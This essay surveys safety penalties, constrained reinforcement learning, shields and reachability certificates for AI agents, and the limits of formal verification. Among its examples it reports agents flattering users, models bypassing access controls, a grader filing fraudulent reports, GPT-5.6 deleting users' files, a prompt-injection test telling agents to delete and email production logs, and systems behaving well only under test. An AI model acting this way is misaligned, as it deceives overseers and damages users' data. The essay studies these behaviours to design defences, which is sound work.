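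Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that is sure to be enough. They study tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state, with no discounting and with rewards between R_MIN and R_MAX. Their "Minmax penalty" is

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C}.

D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C, which measures how much the agent's choices matter, is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely, measured from the starting state where that difference is greatest. Taken literally, this definition makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so the formula makes sense only for policies that differ in safety. For one task of the office agent, R_MIN is 1, R_MAX is 1.1, D is 1 and C is 0.0001, so the formula gives −1,000, which agrees with the direct comparison.

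Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any harsher penalty, the optimal policy is safe whatever the other rewards are. Their claim that any milder penalty leaves it unsafe can't be true of every task, since an agent whose safest route already earns the most reward needs no penalty. They call a policy "safe" if it has the lowest achievable chance of entering an unsafe state, which is a weaker standard than Miller and colleagues use. In one of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' test worlds, a random move replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time, so a "safe" agent that has to pass near lava may still fall in.

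So objectives can guarantee what constraints can if the agent knows its world exactly and maximises the reward exactly as written. Real systems differ from this agent in several ways.

### When the agent misjudges the risk

The penalty needed depends on the risk the agent believes in, not the real one. If the office agent believes that delete rights carry a risk of only 1 in 100,000 per task, the penalty must exceed 10,000 points. The 5,000-point deduction the company first considered would be ample for a well-informed agent. But this agent expects to lose only 0.05 points per task from that deduction, which is less than the 0.1 points it gains from the rights, so it keeps them.

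An agent that underestimates the risk of an accident will correct its mistake only slowly from experience, unless the accident happens. Suppose the agent believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 per task when it is really 1 in 10,000. The chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an accident is 37 per cent at the true risk and 90 per cent at the risk the agent believes, so such a run slightly favours the wrong belief.

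The company could choose a penalty so large that the exact risk hardly matters. A penalty of ten billion points would deter an agent that estimated the risk at anything above 1 in 100 billion. But suppose ordinary work without delete rights also carries a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the records. Each task then earns 1 point but carries an expected penalty of 10, so the best policy is to do nothing. Doing nothing is now technically the only safe policy, so the theorem still holds, but the company no longer has a useful agent.

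Revoking the rights avoids this problem. It removes one route to the bad state and leaves the one-in-a-billion route alone, so the agent keeps working. No one has to estimate the risk of deletion, but the company has to know that the file system enforces permissions and that no other route is open.

### Learning from violations

The theorem describes the best policy, but a learner has to find that policy first. A learner without prior knowledge starts with more or less random actions. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a learner must violate the constraints often enough for the penalty to affect its choices, however carefully the designer has shaped the reward. In a simulator, these violations only waste time, but an office agent learning on the company's only copy of its records could destroy them before the penalty changed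 its behavior.

Larger penalties don't solve this. In the lava world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 points and found that small ones left the agent unsafe, while large ones lengthened training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that gained a point for reaching a goal and lost one for slipping into lava. The agent learned to score reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Agents with a filter that blocked risky moves slipped in only a few times.

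Training can also stop short of the best policy. Miller and colleagues used the penalty from their own formula, yet they still tested the trained network after each of 20 rounds and kept the best performer among those that tested safe. In one scenario, no safe policy appeared until they used a larger network. The selected networks caused no violations in the reported tests, even from starting positions not used in training. In two scenarios, however, these networks used the experimental controller less than an existing method did.

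The proof shows that any fixed policy with a total of zero or more is safe, even if it is not the best one, so an engineer who can calculate the total exactly can check an imperfect policy. An average over trial runs is not enough when results are random, because the trials can miss a rare failure. If the office agent keeps its delete rights, for example, 99 per cent of 100-task trials will show a good score and no lost records.

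### Budgets for violations

Many researchers avoid choosing a penalty by keeping reward and safety apart. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name sets out, the system has a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for a lost database. The aim is to

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E means the average over possible runs and d is a budget that the designer chooses.

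This "constraint" limits an average, so a positive budget permits some violations. Suppose the office agent has 10,000 tasks and a budget of 0.01 lost databases. It can hold delete rights for 100 tasks, with a total risk of about 1 per cent of losing the database, and then give them up. Since the rights increase its reward, the best policy uses the whole budget. A company might reasonably accept a 1 per cent risk, but it should expect the agent to take that risk in full. If violations can recur, an average budget of one per run also allows ten violations in every tenth run and none in the others.

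With a budget of zero, the difference disappears. Costs can't be negative, so an average cost of zero means violations have probability zero, and an exact solution is a safe policy. But the usual algorithms only approach a solution. A *Lagrangian* method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, then raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. At any moment, this is a penalty of size λ. The office agent keeps its rights while λ is below 1,000 and gives them up when λ is above, so λ tends to oscillate around that value. With a budget of zero, λ never falls, but it rises only after the agent has lost some records.

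The overshoot can be large. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, a method called P3O learned faster on average than the two Lagrangian methods but had the largest overshoot of its cost budget during training on all but one task. On a task with a running humanoid, its average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with a hard override that steps in whenever the next state would be unsafe. On a simulated four-rotor drone, the best version of the penalised agent violated the limit up to 35 per cent of the time and the final version 59 per cent, while the override, by construction, allowed no violations.

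### Penalties and enforced limits compared

Dalal and colleagues made an early and influential comparison between a penalty and a constraint, which they called a *safety layer*. The layer sits between the policy and the simulated world and replaces any action that would break a limit with the nearest one that wouldn't. To predict which actions would break a limit, they first trained a small network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then trained agents on four tasks, two with a ball that had to stay inside a box and two with a spaceship that had to avoid walls. With the layer, there were no violations in any of the ten training runs on each task. They also trained agents without the layer, penalising them for coming near a boundary, and tried six widths for the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, only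 the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

The experiment is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. The penalty in the ball task was 1 point, equal to the highest reward per step, whereas Miller and colleagues' formula would require more than 100 points at the same discount rate. The layer also had an advantage because its network had already been trained on random episodes, which ended whenever the ball or ship broke a limit. Its record of zero violations doesn't include those episodes.

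In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) gave penalties a better chance of working by including a large one. They used two tasks, steering a wheeled vehicle along a winding path that leaves the permitted lane and flying a quadrotor through a loop that rises above a permitted ceiling. In both, the agent should follow the path as closely as the limit allows. They trained each method ten times and tested every agent on 1,000 runs.

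| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian penalty | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Enforced layer | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

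The large penalty worked almost as the theory predicts. Roughly ten of the 10,000 quadrotor runs failed, and the worst went 4 millimetres above the ceiling. But the resulting control was too cautious, with errors about twice those of the agents with the enforced layer. The two methods with an explicit cost budget were much less safe than the large penalty, which suggests that calling something a constraint during training matters less than how strongly the algorithm enforces it.

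However, the two results of 100 per cent on the vehicle task don't support equally strong conclusions. The penalised agent's 10,000 clean runs are good evidence of a low failure rate in similar conditions. For the enforced layer, Yun and colleagues also have a proof that covers every permitted starting position, provided that the equations of motion are correct.

Yun and colleagues also removed the layer from trained quadrotor agents, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 per cent to zero. The agents had learned to fly with the layer correcting them and had not learned to avoid the ceiling on their own. When the layer was instead added to agents that had trained without it, every run was safe, but the agents followed the path 41 to 45 per cent less accurately. A system trained under an enforced limit can therefore fail to learn safe behaviour of its own, which leaves it unprotected if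 the limit fails.

### When the better behaviour earns more and still loses

All these agents receive accurate penalties and learn what causes them. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that draws the wrong lesson from accurate rewards. It can answer honestly or flatter users by agreeing with them. Suppose people approve of 80 per cent of honest answers and 60 per cent of flattering ones, so that an agent that understood these rates would be honest.

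But the agent in their model assumes that a single number, θ, is the probability of approval when it agrees with the user, and that 1 − θ is the probability when it disagrees. It therefore cannot represent a world in which people usually approve of both. If it always flatters, it sees 60 per cent approval, sets θ to 0.6 and concludes that honesty would earn only 40 per cent. So it keeps flattering, and its data seem to confirm the choice. An agent that starts out honest sees 80 per cent approval, sets θ to 0.2 and stays honest.

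Rewarding honesty more doesn't change an agent that always flatters. Even if people would approve of 99 per cent of honest answers, the agent never gives one, so it never gets that feedback. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting outcome if and only if both honest answers win approval more than half the time and flattering ones less than half. If both rates are below half, the agent keeps switching between honesty and flattery. For example, if honesty wins approval 40 per cent of the time and flattery 30 per cent, a flattering agent estimates that honesty would earn 70 per cent and switches, then gets only 40 per cent and switches back.

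The paper concludes that safety depends on an agent's built-in beliefs and not on the size of its rewards. For flattery, its theorem supports a milder conclusion, because a designer can still guarantee honesty through rewards alone by making people's approval of flattery rare enough. Exploration also helps. In the first example, the trap holds only if the agent flatters more than 75 per cent of the time, and an agent that tried honesty more often would learn to prefer it. Developers who show a model both kinds of answer to the same question and reward the honest one avoid much of the problem. Still, the paper's model is a clear counterexample to the idea that an agent must end up preferring whichever behaviour earns more.

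### Penalties that a grader must apply

A penalty also works only if the offence is detected. If the company's software detects half of all deletions, the penalty needed to deter the office agent doubles from 1,000 points to 2,000, and if it detects one in a hundred, the penalty must be 100,000. If the software mistakes a deletion for good work, the agent gains from it, and no penalty for deletion will deter it.

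Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a similar case at OpenAI, in which an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The task's automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. In October 2026, another of the company's grading models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

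OpenAI publishes such cases voluntarily. It published the first six reports in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, and Forlini reports that the list had reached 19 by 16 October. These cases show that training had not excluded the behaviour, which is the modest reading of premise 1. Without the number of runs, they don't show how common the behaviour is or whether newer models behave better. Nineteen cases could mean one in a thousand runs, which would be a serious defect, or one in a billion. The count may also be too low, because OpenAI learned of three of the four latest cases only two or three months after they happened.

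OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has had accidents similar to the office agent's. According to The Decoder, it deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to their computers and was running without a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs). The model was trying to set up a temporary folder and wiped the user's home folder instead. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI had already warned that the model might treat any action as permitted unless someone had explicitly prohibited it.

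OpenAI responded by steering users towards safer permission settings and training a successor, GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data. The new training lowers the probability of deletion, and the permission settings can reduce it to zero for any file they put out of the model's reach.

Even perfect training with a finite penalty would leave some probability that a language model gives a penalised answer. The theorem of Miller and colleagues assumes that the system only maximises reward, whereas the common form of training from human feedback only reweights the model's original answers. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions about how a model mixes good and bad behaviour, that a behaviour can still be obtained if training makes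 it rarer without removing it.

After the hospital case, OpenAI again changed both the training and the permissions, improving the grading and cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Better grading makes a model less likely to break into a website if the grader detects the attempt. The block on internet access, if it holds, stops the model from reaching the website even when the grader would miss the attempt.

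## Proving that a system stays out of unsafe states

To prove that a restriction works, engineers have to account for every sequence of permitted actions, including sequences nobody has tried. Control theorists have long done this for aircraft and robots by working backwards from the states they want to avoid.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

In a simple example, a cart moves along a track that ends at a drop. At each step, the controller can raise the cart's speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, up to a top speed of 4. The cart then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. A state consists of the cart's speed and the number of free cells ahead, and the unsafe set contains every state in which the cart has gone over the drop.

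The calculation starts with the unsafe set and adds every state from which all actions lead into it. One such state is speed 2 with no free cells ahead, because the cart still moves one cell after braking. Each later round repeats this step with the enlarged set. The second round adds speed 3 with two free cells, since braking leads to the previous state and any other action sends the cart over the drop. The third adds speed 4 with five free cells. The fourth adds nothing, so the calculation stops, and the remaining states form the safe set. At speed v, the cart is safe if it has at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells ahead, which is six cells at speed 4.

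A monitor that checks only whether the next move goes over the drop would raise no alarm at speed 4 with five free cells. Even if the cart brakes from then on, it reaches speed 2 with no free cells left, where the monitor rejects every action and the cart falls anyway. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, found this weakness in a monitor for a simulated car steered by a language model. They trained the monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a policy for steering out of danger. The pair hardly increased the share of runs in which the car reached its goal safely, because the warnings often came too late for the car to recover.

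The *safety value function* turns the backwards calculation into a formula. Let ℓ(s) be the margin of safety in state s, which is negative in the unsafe set and zero or more elsewhere. For the cart, it is the number of free cells. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards. If each action has one definite result, then

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′)},

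where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The safe set contains exactly the states where V(s) is zero or more. At speed 4 with eight free cells, braking uses up six, so the value is 2. With five free cells it is −1. A shield can use this function to let an action through if the next state has a value of at least zero, and otherwise substitute the safest action available. It then interferes only when it has to.

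### Invariant sets and barrier functions

A set of states is *invariant* if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. Proving this only requires checking single steps, to show that every permitted action from every state in the set leads back into the set. Once the office agent has lost its delete rights and every route to regaining them, the state "no rights, records intact" is an invariant set on its own, and this short proof covers an unlimited number of tasks. The cart's safe set is the largest set outside the unsafe states that some choice of actions can make invariant.

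For systems that move continuously, engineers often look for a *barrier function* instead of calculating backwards. This is a function h that is zero or more on some set of acceptable states and obeys

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. The value of h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. With α at 0.5 per second, for example, h may fall by at most 1 per second when it is 2, and by at most 0.05 per second when it is 0.1. The shield then needs to check only the present moment and not the whole future.

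Finding a suitable function can be difficult, and distance to the hazard often isn't enough. For the cart, distance ignores speed, whereas the number of free cells minus v(v − 1)/2 accounts for both distance and speed. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, point out that filters based only on the shape of nearby obstacles can lead a robot into an unavoidable collision or leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. They use the safety value function itself as the barrier. Finding this function usually takes too much computation, but their robots follow a fixed motion plan that settles at a target. There are no alternative actions to search through, so they can simulate the plan until the robot is close to the target and record the smallest margin along the way.

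If the exact set of reachable states is too hard to compute, engineers can use an *over-approximation*, a larger set that certainly contains it. For example, if the cart's brakes sometimes slip unpredictably, an engineer can assume that they might slip at any step. If the resulting set contains no unsafe state, the proof holds. If it contains one, the cart may still be safe, but the engineer has to refine the calculation or forbid more actions than necessary.

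### A certificate for tool-using agents

Nobody can do such a calculation for a language model directly, because its inner workings are too complicated to analyse. Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by analysing only what surrounds the model. They put a shield between the agent and its tools, and certify a limit on the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before its task ends. The shield uses only the true-or-false facts that stand in for the transcript. Their file-system experiment has four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. For each combination of facts, the shield lists the permitted types of tool call. HALT, which hands control to a person, is always permitted.

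The certificate depends on four assumptions:

- The facts and the next action contain everything that helps to predict the next facts.
- Unsafe states are irreversible.
- The agent can always halt, and halting is safe.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model issued it.

Assuming that the agent can always stop safely removes much of the usual difficulty. Every state outside the unsafe set then belongs to the safe set, so the agent can never be in the position of the cart with five free cells. The assumption is reasonable for most office software but not for a moving car, where, as Pandya and colleagues observe, refusing to steer can cause an accident.

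Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps that any permitted controller could produce from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 once the agent has halted. Elsewhere V_0 is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. For the office agent with delete rights, V_1 is 0.0001 and V_2 is 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0001, or just under 0.0002. The cart calculation assumed the most careful controller possible, whereas this one assumes the most harmful controller that the shield permits. Baheri and Wei prove that no controller can do worse, even one that chooses at random or uses every detail of the transcript.

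The probabilities P are unknown, so they estimate them from logs of past tasks. For each pair of a state and an action, they count the results and then consider every set of probabilities within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where

β = √[(2/n) × ln((2^m − 2)R/δ)].

Here n is the number of observations for that pair, m is the number of possible results, R is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With 4,000 observations, two possible results, 100 pairs and δ at 5 per cent, β is about 0.064, so each result may be up to 3.2 percentage points more likely than in the logs. The recursion uses the probabilities within this range that cause the most harm.

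Logs are not a random sample, because what an agent does next depends on what has just happened. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before looking at the data, use exactly the first n observations and discard the rest. If there are fewer than n, they allow any probabilities for the results on the list, so an action that never appears in the logs is treated as certain to produce its worst possible result.

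By the theorem, with confidence at least 1 − δ, every controller the shield permits has at most the calculated probability of entering the unsafe set within T steps. This holds even if the designers use the same logs to choose the shield. The algorithm for choosing the shield starts by permitting every action, then removes one at a time until the certified risk is within a chosen limit. Where possible, it removes actions that the task doesn't need.

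The certificate still holds when the company changes the model, however capable or hostile the new one is, because the recursion already covers every permitted action at every step. The company needs no new certificate as long as the environment, tools, permissions, facts and definition of harm stay the same. That condition may fail when the environment includes people. If a manager has to confirm each deletion, a more persuasive model may get confirmation more often, and the environment then no longer responds to every model in the same way.

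### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. Moves went wrong 16 per cent of the time, and each run lasted up to 16 steps. Using logs of 12,000 runs and a risk budget of 10 per cent, they built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2 per cent. Its true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent, and a controller designed to choose the most dangerous permitted moves reached the unsafe block in 1.0 per cent of 40,000 runs. They then drew 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget. But the shield forbade half of the moves, about twice as many as it would have forbidden if the method could use all the data.

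They next used logs of 4,000 tasks, in which a scripted agent had never done anything dangerous, to build shields for a simulated file system. The table compares their method with four alternatives.

| How the shield deals with the logs | Certified risk | Harm from a hostile controller | Actions it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
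| Forbids actions seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The scripted agent completed 99 per cent of its tasks behind each of the five shields. The dangerous sequences never appeared in the logs, so the method that treated logged frequencies as true probabilities gave those sequences a probability of zero. A hostile controller then caused harm every time.

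In the last stage, seven controllers used the same shield without adjustment. One was the scripted agent, and the others were three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. Each controller did 150 tasks. In about a quarter of the tasks, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, the share of each controller's tasks that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent. With the shield, none of the 1,050 tasks had an unsafe outcome.

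Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked tasks at its less random setting. The shield blocked exactly the 39 deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. The shield raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent at the same setting, because after a refusal the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed a task at that setting, with or without the shield.

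On their own, 1,050 runs without harm show with 95 per cent confidence only that the average rate of harm is below 0.29 per cent. The theorem gives a stronger guarantee if its assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly tests those assumptions. They held in a small sandbox that the researchers had designed, with models far weaker than the best current ones.

### From one task to a million

A certificate limits the risk of one task, but companies run agents on many. If each task has a certified risk of 10 per cent, the survival bound for repeated risks guarantees only a 0.9^100, or 0.003 per cent, chance of getting through 100 tasks without harm. The grid shield's true worst-case risk of 0.9 per cent per task would still allow a total risk of about 60 per cent over 100 tasks if the controller were hostile each time. Keeping the total risk for a million tasks under 1 per cent requires a limit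 of about 10^−8 per task.

The 5 per cent chance that the logs are misleading doesn't grow in this way, because it concerns whether the system was described accurately. It counts only once while the company uses the same certificate.

A limit of 10^−8 is very hard to support with data. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so supporting a limit of 10^−8 takes about 300 million trials without a failure. The confidence sets need far more, because their formula isn't designed for rare events. With the numbers in the earlier example, bringing the allowance for error down to 10^−8 would take about 40 million billion observations of an action.

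Yet the shield for the file system had a certified risk of zero, to the nearest per cent, after only 4,000 logged tasks. The certified risk can be this low because engineers list in advance which results each action can have. If the list for a permitted action includes harm, β and the certified risk of any route through that action stay above zero however much data there is. The certified risk is exactly zero only if, according to the lists, no sequence of permitted actions can end in harm. The observed frequencies then contribute nothing to the zero. Engineers know that reading a file can't delete it because they know how the file system works, and no number of harmless reads could prove this. Baheri and Wei note that a list can safely include extra results, but the guarantee fails if it omits a possible one.

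Driverless cars operate on public roads without proof that they cannot crash, and people judge them by how often they crash. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This standard suits cars because each crash harms a limited number of people, crashes are common enough to count, and human drivers provide a baseline. The same standard could reasonably apply to the loss of a company database, but not to an irreversible disaster for everyone, because we could not observe repeated disasters to estimate their rate.

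### Safe sets that a network learns

A shield that relies on a few true-or-false facts can't detect whether a half-written answer is about to turn abusive. Two papers from 2025 instead present neural networks trained to estimate the safety value function for language models.

Pandya and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on the outcomes of simulated runs to predict how close an agent would come to failure and suggest a safer action. In a driving simulation, their system was given only a written description of the road. It brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A controller with access to the true positions failed in 13.2 per cent, so some of the system's failures may have been unavoidable. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4 per cent.

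In another task, the agent had to bring the total of a shopping cart under 50 dollars by removing at most five items. The trained system succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training and seven for GPT-4o. Eight carts are too few to tell much from these differences.

Its main defect was overconfidence. In the driving test, it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

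*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same idea to a model's internal activity. The state is a list of numbers that the model computes for the latest piece of text, and an answer is unsafe if a separate program rates it as more likely offensive than not. A small network uses the state to estimate whether the answer in progress will become unsafe. For Llama2-7b, it flagged 98.5 per cent of the answers that turned out offensive, but also 25 per cent of those that did not. About 86 per cent of the model's answers to one set of test prompts were inoffensive, so at those error rates roughly three in five alarms would be false.

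After an alarm, the method tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one with the highest estimated safety. Across five models, this produced inoffensive answers to 54 to 85 per cent of the prompts that otherwise led to offensive ones. The new answers were usually less relevant to the prompt.

These are useful reductions in hazard, but not proofs. A proof requires the recursion or the barrier inequality to hold in every state. A trained network satisfies it approximately in states that resemble its training data, and nothing limits its error elsewhere. An agent that searches hard for a high reward could find the states whose safety the network overestimates. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists as an open problem whether learned certificates remain valid under approximation and on unfamiliar inputs.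 Even a perfect boundary in Karnik and Bansal's system would guarantee only that the rating program accepts the answer. Their calculation also assumes that the model always chooses the most likely next word, which deployed models often don't.

A network can contribute to a proof if it only proposes a barrier function and a separate program checks the inequality in every state. If the check succeeds, the proof holds regardless of how the network arrived at its proposal. But there may be far too many states to check.

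### What a computer can check

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. A grid with 100 points per quantity has 10,000 states for two quantities, such as position and speed, and a trillion for six. The four facts in the file-system experiment give 16 combinations, but 30 facts would give more than a billion. The driving system of Pandya and colleagues reads 370 × 1,024 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, the number of states would have about 114,000 digits. Karnik and Bansal use a neural network because a grid is infeasible for descriptions of this size. Kushwaha and Biron regard such high-dimensional settings, along with settings where the system sees only part of the state, as the main barrier to scaling these methods up.

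Some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method, even on an unlimited computer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a result of this kind and also presents a design for *corrigible* agents, which accept correction and shutdown. The design gives an agent five objectives, in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task. They are weighted so that the agent never gains by giving up a more important objective for a less important one. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where the agent can act, switch itself off or wait for approval, an agent that exactly maximises the weighted combination of these objectives will always wait. This guarantee, like that of a sufficiently large penalty, comes from the objective.

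When an agent learns its objectives imperfectly and plays many rounds, the bound on its chance of failure is the size of the errors multiplied by several factors. One factor is the sum of (1/γ)^t over the rounds, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later. For ten rounds and γ = 0.3, that sum is about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny.

These guarantees apply only to agents with this design. Nayebi proves that no program can decide for every possible agent, including those an attacker has modified, whether it will ever misbehave. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if and only if P finishes. Deciding whether this agent is safe requires deciding whether P ever finishes. This is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every P.

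Engineers can still prove properties of particular agents, since they don't need one method that works for all of them. The theorem matters even less if a shield limits the agent's actions. If no permitted action can delete the records, the agent built from P can't delete them, whether or not P finishes. Baheri and Wei's proof doesn't depend on the controller's code, so it covers controllers that nobody could analyse.

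If the number of steps is fixed and each step has finitely many possibilities, the question becomes decidable, because a computer can in principle check every case. This is fast for a small table of states, and Baheri and Wei needed only a few seconds per shield on one processor core. For general programs it can take far too long, because each additional random bit doubles the number of cases.

Nayebi's proof doesn't establish the claim that a verifier can efficiently check whether the probability of a violation within a fixed horizon is exactly zero. The verifier in the proof runs simulations and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter, so it would almost certainly approve an agent that commits violations in 10 per cent of runs.

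### The claims in *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) is much more pessimistic and claims that verifying the safety of a capable system is intractable even if some errors are acceptable. The proof uses a policy with m yes-or-no inputs that acts unsafely whenever those inputs make a certain logical formula false, so the policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all inputs. Checking this is *coNP-complete*, which means that one counterexample is enough to show the policy is unsafe, but no known method is fast for every formula. The argument is correct for perfect safety.

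Yao's proof establishes very little about imperfect safety. A formula with m yes-or-no inputs has 2^m possible input combinations. If it isn't always true, it is false for at least one of them, and the proof covers only tolerances below 2^−m. Yao concludes that a tolerance of one in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, and a computer can test all of the roughly 537 million combinations of 29 inputs. For larger systems, the theorem doesn't apply at that tolerance. About three billion random tests without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a billion with 95 per cent confidence, at least for inputs like those in the tests.

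In reply to a similar objection, Yao argues that good average performance isn't reassuring, because a capable system with the wrong aims will search for the worst cases. This is a good reason to distrust random tests, but it doesn't extend the theorem to larger tolerances. The theorem is also about a method that would have to work for every policy, but engineers can choose designs that are easy to check.

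The paper's other main claim is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a neural network, so that training would almost never find one. The proof is meant to show that there is an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one. But one step in the proof is that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its settings. If so, a network with more margin than it needs stays safe under any small enough change, and the safe networks around it fill a region with positive volume. In an experiment in the same paper, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372 per cent) had a hazard below 1 per cent, so policies that were safe by that standard were rare but did occur.

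## Whether the model and the list of unsafe states can be trusted

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check every state that one part of its landing computer could enter. Such a check can rule out errors in a design, but it can't show that the parachute will open or that no transistor will fail.

Proofs about AI systems have the same limit. Each relies on a *world model* (a mathematical description of the dynamics) and a list of unsafe states. If either is wrong, the system can do serious harm even when the proof is valid.

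### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues call their plan for such proofs *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model that describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a certificate. A gate holds back every output until the verifier approves it, so the system can remain a black box.

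The certificate may allow some risk, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Agustin Martinez Suñe pointed this out to a critic who thought the plan required a failure rate of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would give. World models range from no model at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model proven to agree with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the verdicts of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want. A short hand-written specification is enough for some uses, such as a computer that must refuse anyone without the right password.

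They argue that dangerous systems need such guarantees because testing can't give enough confidence. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. A driverless car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record becomes a poor guide if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive towards them. It is also hard to catch a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. But the bridge comparison supports better theory more than it supports proof, because structural engineers calculate loads and add a margin, and a few of their bridges still collapse.

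The central objection comes from Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool that about a million developers use, likes formal verification but thinks this framework only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort asking directly what could go wrong.

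Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing the model down at least lets others challenge them. That is fair, although stating an assumption doesn't make it true. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs an accurate model of only one route to the bad state, while a defender needs to know about all of them.

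### One missing transition

According to the short proof, the office agent can't lose the records once it has no delete rights and no way to regain them. But the database may also have a setting for how many days to keep old records, which the agent can change because someone once needed it to. If the agent enters zero, a clean-up program deletes everything overnight. The model doesn't include this transition, so the certified risk stays at zero. If the agent makes this mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the real risk is the same as when it had delete rights.

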